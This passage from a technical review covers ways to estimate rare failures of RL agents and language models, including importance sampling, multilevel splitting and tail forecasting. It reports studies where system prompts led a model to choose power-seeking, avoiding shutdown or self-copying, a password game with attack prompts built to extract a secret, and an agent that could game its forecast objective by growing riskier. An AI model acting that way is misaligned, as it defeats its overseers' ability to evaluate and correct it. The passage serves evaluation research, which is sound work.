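| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |

In all nine results, the worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But only CPO kept its average cost within the budget, so an evaluator could have rejected the policies in the other eight without looking at the tail.

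CPO is not a good example of a hidden-tail policy either, because its track record was poor. Its total reward was about a ninth of what the best algorithms earned. The figures are also imprecise, since each averages at most four training runs and each run's tail cost was estimated from ten episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on navigation tasks with many hazards, in 38 training runs. One let the robot observe how much of its safety budget remained. Another predicted a range of future costs for each action and penalized the worst part of that range. None of the four brought the tail cost within budget. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped earning reward, yet their worst episodes on PointGoal1 still had an average cost above about 130.

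The results were much better for simulated bodies that had to move quickly without breaking a speed limit. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that penalizes the predicted tail of the costs, kept the worst 10% within budget in every run on three of four such tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth.

The tail penalty doesn't seem to explain this success. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized the average predicted cost also stayed within the tail budget on both tasks where the researchers tried it. SAC-Lagrangian, one of the standard algorithms, did so in single runs on the same two tasks after the researchers lowered its target for average cost from 25 to 10 or 5.

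Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when safe episodes can also earn a high reward. A runner can stay just below the speed limit and still travel far. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes earned almost nothing or were too rare. On one, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in only 7% of episodes. The explanation is plausible, but some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible, since at least one method controlled the tail on every running task and none did on any navigation task.

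In a further test, the researchers varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, with a single training run for each setting. With two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes stayed within budget, but the worst ten had an average cost of 116. The six episodes that went over budget must have averaged at least 177, or about seven times the budget. An evaluator who ran such a policy for 20 episodes would have about a 29% chance of seeing none that went over budget.

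### Training on the tail itself

A developer can also train an agent directly on its worst outcomes, but each update then uses very few of the episodes. Davar and colleagues give the example of a learner that runs 2,000 episodes per update and minimizes the CVaR at the worst 0.2%, so only four episodes determine the estimate.

Their remedy comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare, very large values. For many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. It has two parameters: a scale σ, and a shape ξ that measures how heavy the tail is. The learner fits both to all the losses above the threshold and extrapolates to the worst fraction q:

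CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(loss > u)/q

Suppose 5% of episodes lose more than $10, σ is $2, and the learner wants the CVaR at the worst 0.1%, so s is 50. The formula gives about $45 if ξ is 0.4 and about $20 if ξ is close to zero. The result depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which the learner has to estimate mostly from moderate losses.

Davar and colleagues tested their method on a hedging problem with one adjustable number. The method came closer to the best setting than learning from the raw worst cases did, especially when episodes were scarce, but neither approach converged to it.

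*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to neural networks. Two networks learned to hedge a call option that pays out almost only after a rare upward jump in the share price. Both minimized CVaR at the worst 0.1%, but one estimated it from the raw worst cases and the other by extrapolation. On 100,000 ordinary paths, each made an average profit of $1.31. The researchers then tested both on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of markets in which the option pays most:

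| Loss on extreme paths | Raw worst cases | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $17.49 | $10.03 |
| Exceeded on 5% of paths | $49.22 | $35.46 |
| Largest | $114.27 | $84.36 |

The improvement may not be a pure reduction in risk. On the ordinary paths, the extrapolating network's median profit was lower, at $0.40 instead of $0.63. The extreme paths all contain steep price rises, because the researchers selected them by the option's payoff. A network that held more shares would do well on them but could lose more when prices fell. The extrapolating network's largest loss on the ordinary paths was slightly smaller, which is somewhat reassuring, but a separate test on the steepest falls would provide better evidence.

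Extrapolation also assumes that catastrophic losses continue the pattern of moderate ones. Policy B has no moderate losses, so its clean record gives the method nothing to fit. The method would fall back on the raw worst cases and estimate a CVaR of zero.

Another approach counts every outcome but gives large losses much more weight. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, trained agents on an exponential utility:

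(1/β) × ln E[e^(βR)]

Here R is the total reward. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse, and when β is near zero, the score is approximately the average of R plus β/2 times the variance of R. If R is the proportional return on the budget and β is −3, Policy A scores 0.05%. Policy B scores −0.8% with crashes at their true frequency, a much milder penalty than the MPPM's −8.9%. On its clean record, Policy B scores 0.10% and again beats Policy A.

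In their portfolio test, Jonnalagadda and colleagues had agents trade ten large American stocks and a proxy for the rest of the market. The agents trained on data from 2013 to 2019. The researchers used data from 2020 to choose among them and data from 2021 to 2023 for the final test. In that final period, all three risk-averse agents made money, the risk-neutral agent lost 90%, and the three risk-seeking agents lost between 50% and 85%. The researchers attribute these losses to heavy borrowing.

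The risk-neutral agent later lost 90%, but its 2020 record gave little warning of this. Its Sharpe ratio that year was 0.42, higher than those of two of the three risk-averse agents, so selecting on 2020 Sharpe ratios would have favored it over both.

The exact figures may be unreliable because two of the risk-averse agents have a positive total return and a negative Sharpe ratio for the same period. With a risk-free rate of zero, that is impossible for a single series of returns, so the figures may combine several training runs. A comparison agent trained on CVaR earned more than the risk-averse agent that the researchers selected, and had a smaller fall from its peak.

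### Tails that the researchers already knew

In most of these experiments, the researchers built the tail into the simulator, so it was present in both training and testing. It was also fairly mild. The GARCH market draws its daily shocks from a normal distribution, so over the 6.3 million days in the test set, a fall of more than five standard deviations should occur about twice, and one of more than six almost never. The researchers also limited how much the networks could borrow, which may have kept them from making larger bets.

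The robot tasks also limit how much damage a policy can do. In the running tasks, an episode's total cost can be at most 1,000, or 40 times the budget, whereas Policy B loses 900 times its usual gain in a crash. Chen and colleagues used real prices instead of inventing the tail, but this left them with only one price history to test on.

The experiments show that agents will take on tail risk when their training objective makes it worthwhile. They provide much less evidence about whether evaluators can detect that risk from a clean record. Policy B would crash about 200 times in 100,000 test episodes, so evaluators would notice without a special method. None of these studies includes a harder test in which crashes are too rare to appear in the evaluators' data and evaluators must tell hidden-tail policies from ordinary ones using only clean episodes.

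## Experiments: searching for rare failures

When crashes are too rare to appear in ordinary test runs, an evaluator can create the conditions that cause them. This distorts the failure count because dangerous conditions come up far more often in testing than they would in use, but the evaluator can correct exactly for this.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that an episode starts from conditions x in normal use, and f(x) the probability that the agent then fails. The failure rate p is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all conditions. Now suppose the evaluator draws conditions from a different distribution Q, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

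p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from Q, with each failure weighted by P(x)/Q(x). So the evaluator runs n episodes from Q, adds up the weights of those that failed, and divides by n. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average for any proposal Q that can produce every condition from which the agent might fail.

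Suppose Policy B crashes only when a supplier goes bankrupt. Bankruptcies occur in 1% of episodes and the policy crashes in a fifth of those, so its usual crash rate is 2 in 1,000. In a simulator, the evaluator can make the supplier go bankrupt in half of all episodes. Each crash then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The evaluator should see about 25 crashes in 250 episodes, which gives an estimated crash rate of 25 × 0.02/250 = 0.2%.

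The variance of one weighted result is 0.1 × 0.02² − 0.002² = 0.000036. For plain sampling it is 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.001996, about 55 times as large.

| | Plain sampling | Bankruptcy in half of episodes | Bankruptcy in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes in 250 episodes | 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| Variance per episode | 0.001996 | 0.000036 | 0.000016 |
| Episodes for a standard error of 20% of the true rate | 12,500 | 225 | 100 |

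The option that looks best, simulating a bankruptcy every time, is safe only if nothing else can cause a crash. Suppose bankruptcies cause half of Policy B's crashes and a type of fraud the evaluator hasn't thought of causes the rest, always in episodes without a bankruptcy. If the evaluator simulates only bankruptcies, the estimated crash rate will approach 0.1%, half the true rate, and running more episodes will only make the evaluator more confident in that wrong estimate.

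Simulating bankruptcies in half the episodes keeps the estimate correct on average, since the other half can still contain fraud. But 250 episodes have an 88% chance of including no crash from fraud. In that case, the estimate will be around 0.1% with an apparent standard error of 0.03%, which makes the true rate of 0.2% look implausible. If one such crash occurs, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to more than four times the true rate.

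Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of variance:

variance of the estimate = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the failure rate under the proposal, and χ² measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the natural mix. When only bankruptcies cause crashes, the two terms in the brackets are 9 and 0. With fraud included, they are about 19 and 480, and the variance rises back to that of plain sampling. The proposal therefore has to make every route to failure more common, in roughly natural proportions, and not just raise the overall failure rate.

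### Learning where an agent fails

An evaluator may not know which starting conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues, who brought importance sampling to the testing of trained RL agents, trained a neural network to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. They showed that the estimated failure rate has the lowest variance when the evaluator samples each condition in proportion to P(x)√f(x), where P(x) is the condition's natural frequency. If two conditions are equally common, the evaluator should sample one with a 4% chance of failure twice as often as one with a 1% chance.

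The finished agent fails too rarely to provide training data for a failure predictor, so the researchers used records of its earlier, less reliable versions. The predictor learned from each episode's starting conditions, the stage of training, and, for agents that explored by acting partly at random, the amount of randomness. To test the finished agent, the researchers drew ordinary starting conditions, kept each with a probability that rose with its predicted risk, and ran the agent only from those they kept. Discarding a condition takes almost no computation compared with running an episode.

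They tried this on the simulated humanoid and on a simulated car that drove on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The figures for finding one failure are medians over five agents:

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
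| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Plain sampling took an expected 77 hours to find a case where the humanoid fell. With the predictor, it took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The improvement was much smaller for estimating the failure rate, about 15-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, because the estimate has to account for all failures, while a single failure is enough to show that an agent is unsafe.

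The predictor helped most where plain sampling found no failures. In the comparison of 50 humanoid agents, plain sampling had left 36 tied. The predictor quickly exposed the weak ones and led to an agent more than three times as reliable.

A simpler search was less effective. The researchers reran the finished agents from every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. This found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents or in any of the driving agents, for which few of the recorded conditions were still relevant. An agent can learn to handle the cases it once failed and still have the underlying weakness.

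Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor works only if the finished agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. To rely less on this assumption, they have the predictor on the humanoid task assign a higher risk to conditions unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the search and using the estimate from plain sampling if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

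### Multilevel splitting

Another way to reach a rare event is through a chain of less rare ones. This method, multilevel splitting, needs a risk score s, a continuous measure of how close an agent came to failure. The evaluator sets a series of rising levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, with failure at the last, and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next:

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

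Suppose the evaluator starts 1,000 runs and 100 reach the first level. The evaluator discards the rest, copies those 100 until there are 1,000 runs again, and continues them with fresh randomness. If a tenth of the runs reach each of six successive levels, the failure rate is one in a million. When the stages are independent, about 6,000 partial runs give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million complete runs for the same precision.

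Uesato and colleagues did not use this approach because their agents' records showed only whether each episode had ended in failure. Policy B has the same problem, since it has no moderate losses to serve as intermediate levels. The supplier's debts might serve as a risk score, but only for an evaluator who already suspects the supplier. The approach is easier to apply to driving, where the distance to the nearest obstacle is an obvious score.

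Researchers have since applied rare-event methods to other kinds of neural network. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) credits Webb and colleagues with using multilevel splitting on computer vision models in 2019, and extends the method to language models. These can fail rarely in two ways. An unusual input may trigger the failure, or a familiar prompt may occasionally produce a bad reply, because the model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of likely ones.

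Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), posed the problem of estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu used this problem with models of one to four layers and rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero.

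Parulekar and Liu's alternative, adaptive splitting, works on the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its next token. The risk score is the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, and the algorithm sets each level from the scores of the current copies. Its estimates centered closer to the true rates than those of the main competing method, which tended to be too high. But the competing method scored better on a measure that heavily penalizes underestimates. An evaluator worried about hidden tails might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side.

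The error in adaptive splitting comes mainly from drawing activations from a fitted statistical distribution instead of from real text. Where the fit was poor in the tails, some estimates were far too low. The method uses stored activations, so it doesn't have to search through inputs, but it needs more computation than its competitor because the copies have to move through many steps in sequence. The reference rates came from plain sampling with 4.3 billion inputs, and the rarest was based on only about four occurrences.

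### Splitting unfinished replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to rare replies to a fixed prompt. The model writes many replies in parallel. At each checkpoint, the algorithm groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies replies in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Since all the text comes from the original model, the estimate is correct on average for any grouping.

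The quality of the grouping still determines how many samples the method needs. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of producing a toxic story. With the best grouping, weighted ensembles needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. The best versions grouped unfinished stories by the model's activations early on and by toxicity later. The beginning of a story often gives little sign of a toxic ending, and grouping stories by their toxicity so far did worse than plain sampling. Random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

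Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs of 14,336 samples was larger than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain, because a million plain samples contained only about 13 toxic stories. Small differences in accuracy between the methods in this test therefore mean little.

### Proposals for language models

Importance sampling can save much more than this if the evaluator has a good proposal. For a language model, the proposal is another distribution over replies that makes failures more common. The evaluator weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Each token contributes a factor to this ratio, so small differences compound over a long reply, and a few samples can dominate the estimate.

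Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a single test can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, taking its most likely token at each step, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

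Their importance sampling matched these plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Its accuracy at much lower rates hasn't been confirmed, because 10,000 plain samples are too few to check them. An automated judge classifies which replies are harmful, so its errors affect the estimate.

The wording of a request may affect the estimated failure rate more than sampling error does. When the researchers had each request reworded 25 times without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, the estimate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%. A precise failure rate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a similar prompt.

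Yang and colleagues estimated much lower rates by building the proposal iteratively. At each step, their algorithm makes the target event more likely and penalizes the proposal for departing from the original model. They tested it mainly on artificial events, such as a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, because accurate reference rates for these can be calculated down to about one in a billion.

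For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples from a trained proposal were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. Even with the proposal's training included, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The gain was smaller for more complicated events. When a text had to contain three particular words in any order, the method was at most 11 times as efficient as plain sampling, and for a combination that occurred in 0.7% of texts it was well under one-hundredth as efficient.

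The main danger, as in the fraud example, is that a proposal may concentrate on some routes to an event and neglect others. The observed weights can then look stable because the neglected routes never appear in the samples. Yang and colleagues add the penalty to limit this, but they acknowledge that the observed weights can't prove that the proposal covers every route.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often a model fine-tuned to avoid writing insecure code still fails. Their method uses a series of proposals in which the failure becomes steadily more common, and it collects labeled samples from one where failures are frequent. It then estimates the original failure rate in two ways, by importance sampling and by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly along the series.

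With about 1,000 labeled samples per batch, 37 of 41 straight-line estimates fell within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting. The rarest failures had rates below 1 in 10,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of samples. The method also needs a larger number of unlabeled samples to choose where to measure, but these are easy to obtain.

For 12 of the rates, the researchers checked what share of the directly counted failures involved a program that also appeared among the proposal's failures. Six of the results, with each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, are:

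| Share covered by the proposal | Importance sampling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 61% | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave an estimate about one-eightieth of the true rate, and even the top of its 95% interval was one-fiftieth of the true rate. In the second row, a rare failure appeared once, and its large weight pushed the estimate far too high. The straight-line fit did better where coverage was poor, but it assumes the relationship is linear, and it was off by a factor of eight in one case and five in another.

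An evaluator can't calculate coverage in practice, because that requires the direct count the method is meant to replace. Comparing the two estimates is a partial check. In the first row they differ by a factor of 100, which is a clear warning, but in the third row they differ by only a factor of three even though both are far too low.

All three methods require access to the model's weights or token probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that an evaluator can query but not inspect.

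### Failures that nobody has named

All of these methods estimate the rate of a failure defined beforehand, and changing the definition afterward can make the estimate inaccurate. Liu and colleagues collected samples using one toxicity threshold and then lowered it, so that more stories counted as toxic. At the lowest threshold, estimates from two methods that used proposals, including that of Angell and colleagues, were about 60% too low. The best weighted ensembles stayed within about 2% because their samples came from the original model.

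This limit is fairly mild for an agent that manages a budget, because the evaluator can define failure as losing more than half the budget, whatever the cause. A complete definition is harder to write for a coding agent, because a test for deleted databases won't detect leaked passwords.

Coverage and simulator realism matter more when nobody has identified the risk a policy is exposed to. A proposal distribution built around known dangers may not sample an unknown one any more often. Uesato and colleagues' predictor partly avoids this problem because it learns from recorded failures and doesn't need anyone to explain them. Whether it would reveal a hidden-tail policy depends on how the policy came about.

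If a capped penalty hid the size of the loss, the training records still contain the crashes, and the predictor can learn from them as long as the records show the true losses. If the loss arrives after the episode ends, the evaluator has to run longer episodes to find it. If the loss never occurred in training, the predictor has no examples of it. It may instead learn from earlier versions' clumsy mistakes and direct the search toward conditions that the finished agent handles well.

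No proposal distribution can find a hazard that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator includes a hazard at the wrong frequency, the estimated crash rate will be wrong too, because the weights depend on P(x). For example, if the simulator puts bankruptcies at 0.1% of episodes instead of 1%, the estimate will be ten times too low. The evaluator can limit the effect of this error by reporting the bankruptcy rate separately from the crash rate within bankruptcies. It is useful to know that Policy B crashes in a fifth of bankruptcies even if nobody knows how common bankruptcies are.

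Some plain sampling is still worth keeping, as Uesato and colleagues recommend. In the example where half of the 250 episodes include a bankruptcy, only the other 125 could reveal the fraud. If none of those 125 crashes, the crash rate in episodes without a bankruptcy could still be as high as about 2.4% by the rule of three, and simulating more bankruptcies will not lower that bound.

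## Experiments: forecasting the worst case from near misses

An evaluator can also estimate the risk of a failure without causing one. The searches in the previous section cause failures on purpose, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. An engineer with 50 years of river levels can estimate the height of a once-in-200-years flood, even if the records contain no such flood, because the highest recorded levels usually follow a regular pattern. An evaluator can use an agent's near misses in the same way.

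### Extending a line through the highest scores

The method needs a risk score that differs between prompts even when none of them produces a failure. If none of 1,000 prompts draws a harmful reply, a count of failures makes all 1,000 look equally safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead scores each prompt by its probability of drawing a harmful reply, which is often small but not zero. An evaluator can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the same prompt. For one specific reply, the evaluator can calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities.

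Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities one prompt at a time. Jones and colleagues forecast how high the probability will be for the worst of n prompts in deployment, using a much smaller test:

1. Measure the probability p for each of M test prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Rank the scores, and assume that a fraction i/(M + 1) of all prompts score above the i-th highest.
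3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these fractions for the ten highest scores: ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Find the score that one prompt in n should exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which Davar and colleagues used to train agents on their worst outcomes. For many distributions, at high enough scores, each equal increase in the score cuts the fraction of cases above it by a roughly constant factor, so the logarithm of that fraction falls in a nearly straight line.

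For example, suppose an evaluator tests 999 prompts. The worst has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, the tenth worst has a 0.01% chance, and the eight between them lie on the same line. A test with one reply per prompt would probably find no harm at all. The fitted line has a = −3.32 and b = −11.98, which gives these forecasts:

| Rarity of the prompt | Score ψ | Chance of a harmful reply |
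|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.14 | 32% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 0.55 | 56% |

So a deployment of 100,000 prompts should include about one that draws a harmful reply at least a third of the time, roughly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models from 2024 would reply with one fixed sentence containing the key information. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, by fitting a line to the top ten scores. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores.

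In a separate test, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They then used multiple-choice questions to see which system prompts led the model to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Normal distribution |
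|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The line did better on all four, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Since 72% of its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000.

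The forecasts tended to err on the safe side. Only 34% were too low, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

Producing a fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm, so the researchers ran a smaller test in which they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. They forecast whether the worst prompt would elicit the information more than half the time, and 75% of the forecasts were right. All these tests drew their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, and no deployment set was more than a few thousand times as large as its evaluation set. Commercial models can receive billions of prompts, so applying the method to them would require extrapolating much further than anyone has checked.

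### Why the line can miss

According to Schwarzer and Niekum, an accurate forecast requires two assumptions. The tail has to be log-linear, which means that the straight line continues as far as the deployment reaches. The test set also has to be representative, which here means that it includes the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. They divide the forecast error, counted as positive when the forecast is too high, into three parts:

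error ≈ noise + curvature − missing rare inputs

The noise arises because the evaluator doesn't know how rare each test input is. The highest of 999 scores might belong to a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 prompt, but the method always treats it as 1 in 1,000. Relative to the spread of the tail, this noise has the same distribution for every model. With ten scores, it pushes the forecast upward on average, which may help explain why most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a forecast of the worst score among 100 times as many inputs as the test used will, on average, match the worst score among about 460 times as many.

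A straight-line forecast will be too high if scores level off toward a maximum, as losses do when an agent can't lose more than its budget, and too low if the worst scores grow faster than the line.

The forecast is too low, sometimes by a lot, when the test misses rare inputs. Suppose a few prompts in every thousand use an unusually effective attack, and the test happens to contain none. The line is then fitted only to ordinary prompts. Fitting a different curve might correct for curvature, but it couldn't account for the attack, because the test data contain no examples of it.

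Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on 85,601 real prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and the dataset marks as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from two families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, with 44 test prompts per forecast.

For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Reporting each model's worst size makes the errors look larger, and a test of 44 prompts is smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used. But these errors underestimated the risk, and nobody had designed the prompts to defeat the method.

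### Training the agent to be predictable

If an agent's behavior on common inputs carries little information about rare ones, a better forecasting method won't help. A developer can instead change the agent. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to be easy to evaluate by maximizing

average total reward − β × (squared error of the evaluator's estimate)

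where β sets how much accuracy matters. If the evaluator's method is fixed, raising β can never increase the average total reward of the best policy, and it may lower it. The researchers reduced this cost by training the evaluator alongside the agent. Their evaluator is a neural network that sees how the agent does in a few short test runs and predicts its total reward from other starting states.

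On three simulated-body tasks, the agents earned about as much reward as ordinarily trained ones. The evaluator's average error was lower than that of the best standard method, which estimates performance from training records, on the first task (4.2 versus 5.3) and the second (13.9 versus 35.3), but slightly higher on the third (16.5 versus 15.8). In a navigation task, the evaluator beat the standard methods even when the test runs took place in an open field and the real task had obstacles.

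These predictions concern average total reward, so they could be accurate for an agent with a very bad worst case. Schwarzer and Niekum apply the idea to the tail. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the simulated deployment, and adjust the agent to reduce the squared error.

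If the forecast is too low, an agent could make it more accurate by becoming more dangerous, because raising the risk of ordinary cases also raises the forecast. To prevent this, the researchers discard any part of an update that works by raising a risk score. Without this safeguard, an early version of the training cut the squared error of the forecasts from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, the same version made the agent safer but the forecasts worse. The final version, which among other changes draws a new random split at every step, improved both safety and forecast accuracy.

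They tested the final version in two settings. In the password game, a small language model is instructed never to reveal a secret password, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contain text optimized to defeat the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one.

In the gridworld, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The risk score is the agent's regret, the gap between its expected total reward and the best possible. About 0.15% of layouts contain many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually includes none of this kind, and a deployment of 1,920 includes about three.

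The table shows how much each method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords or layouts. Direct training lowers the risk scores without regard to the forecast, and calibration corrects the forecasts with a linear formula fitted to the training tasks.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | under 6-fold | 6-fold |
| Direct training | under 6-fold | 15-fold |
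| Direct training and calibration | under 6-fold | 26-fold |
| Forecast training | about 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Forecast training and calibration | about 75-fold | 52-fold |

In the password game, forecast training reduced the typical error from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of about 2. It lowered the highest failure probability about as much as direct training did. The evidence for forecast training is weaker in the gridworld, where direct training improved the raw forecast just as much and forecast training did better only after calibration. But forecast training raised the agent's average total reward by 27%, compared with 18% for direct training.

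Much of the gain in the password game came from pushing all the risk scores down and closer together, which shrinks every kind of forecast error. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts.

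In both main settings, the training tasks included the rare attacks and traps, so the agent could learn to handle them. This brought the scores for those cases closer to the line. Training does not help in this way when a danger is missing from both the training tasks and the test.

### Policy B has no near misses

Policy B is an extreme case of missing rare inputs. If the risk score is the loss in each episode, the ten worst scores on a clean record are all zero, so the forecast has no slope to extrapolate.

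Adding noise lets the method fit a line, but the forecast still isn't useful. Suppose Policy B's ordinary returns were normally distributed, with the same average of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.37%. Using 250 clean episodes, the method would typically forecast a worst loss of about 1.4% in 10,000 episodes, but about 20 of those 10,000 would each lose 90%.

This situation is likely to arise. If a fraction ε of episodes crash, the chance that a test of M episodes contains no crash but a deployment of N contains at least one is

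(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

For Policy B, with 250 test episodes and 2,500 in deployment, this is 60%.

No other way of extrapolating the losses would solve the problem. A harmless policy could have the same returns as Policy B except that it never crashes. When no crash occurs during the test, any sequence of results is equally likely from either policy. A method that uses only those results must make the same forecast for both, so it will be badly wrong about at least one. A longer test helps only if it includes a crash, and the evaluator then no longer needs near misses to discover the danger.

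### Scores that would reveal the danger

To forecast Policy B's crash, the evaluator needs a score that differs between Policy B and its lookalike on ordinary days. Suppose Policy B crashes because it leaves 90% of its budget with one supplier, which occasionally goes bankrupt. The score could then be the share of the budget left with a single supplier, which would be 90% even in episodes without a bankruptcy. The evaluator could see the danger without fitting a line, but could not tell from the score how often suppliers fail.

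A stress test gives a similar score. The evaluator replays each clean episode with one change, such as a bankrupt supplier or a 30% fall in prices, and records the loss. The evaluator has to think of the right change but doesn't need to know its probability. If these losses vary across episodes, the evaluator can also extrapolate from the highest ones to estimate how exposed the agent might become in a longer deployment.

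When a failure builds up gradually, the score can be the margin to a limit, such as a trading agent's cash reserve above its broker's minimum. Recording the smallest margin during the episode helps more than recording the margin at the end. A put seller may come close to ruin halfway through a month and still finish with a profit, so the monthly return would not show the near miss. Margins are less useful for sudden failures, since a supplier may pay every bill on time until the day it closes.

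Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor could also supply a score, though not for dangers that never caused a failure in training.

To Schwarzer and Niekum's knowledge, the gridworld experiment was the first to use the forecasting method outside language models, so the case for using it on an agent that manages a budget is based on argument rather than experiments.

### Training can spoil the score

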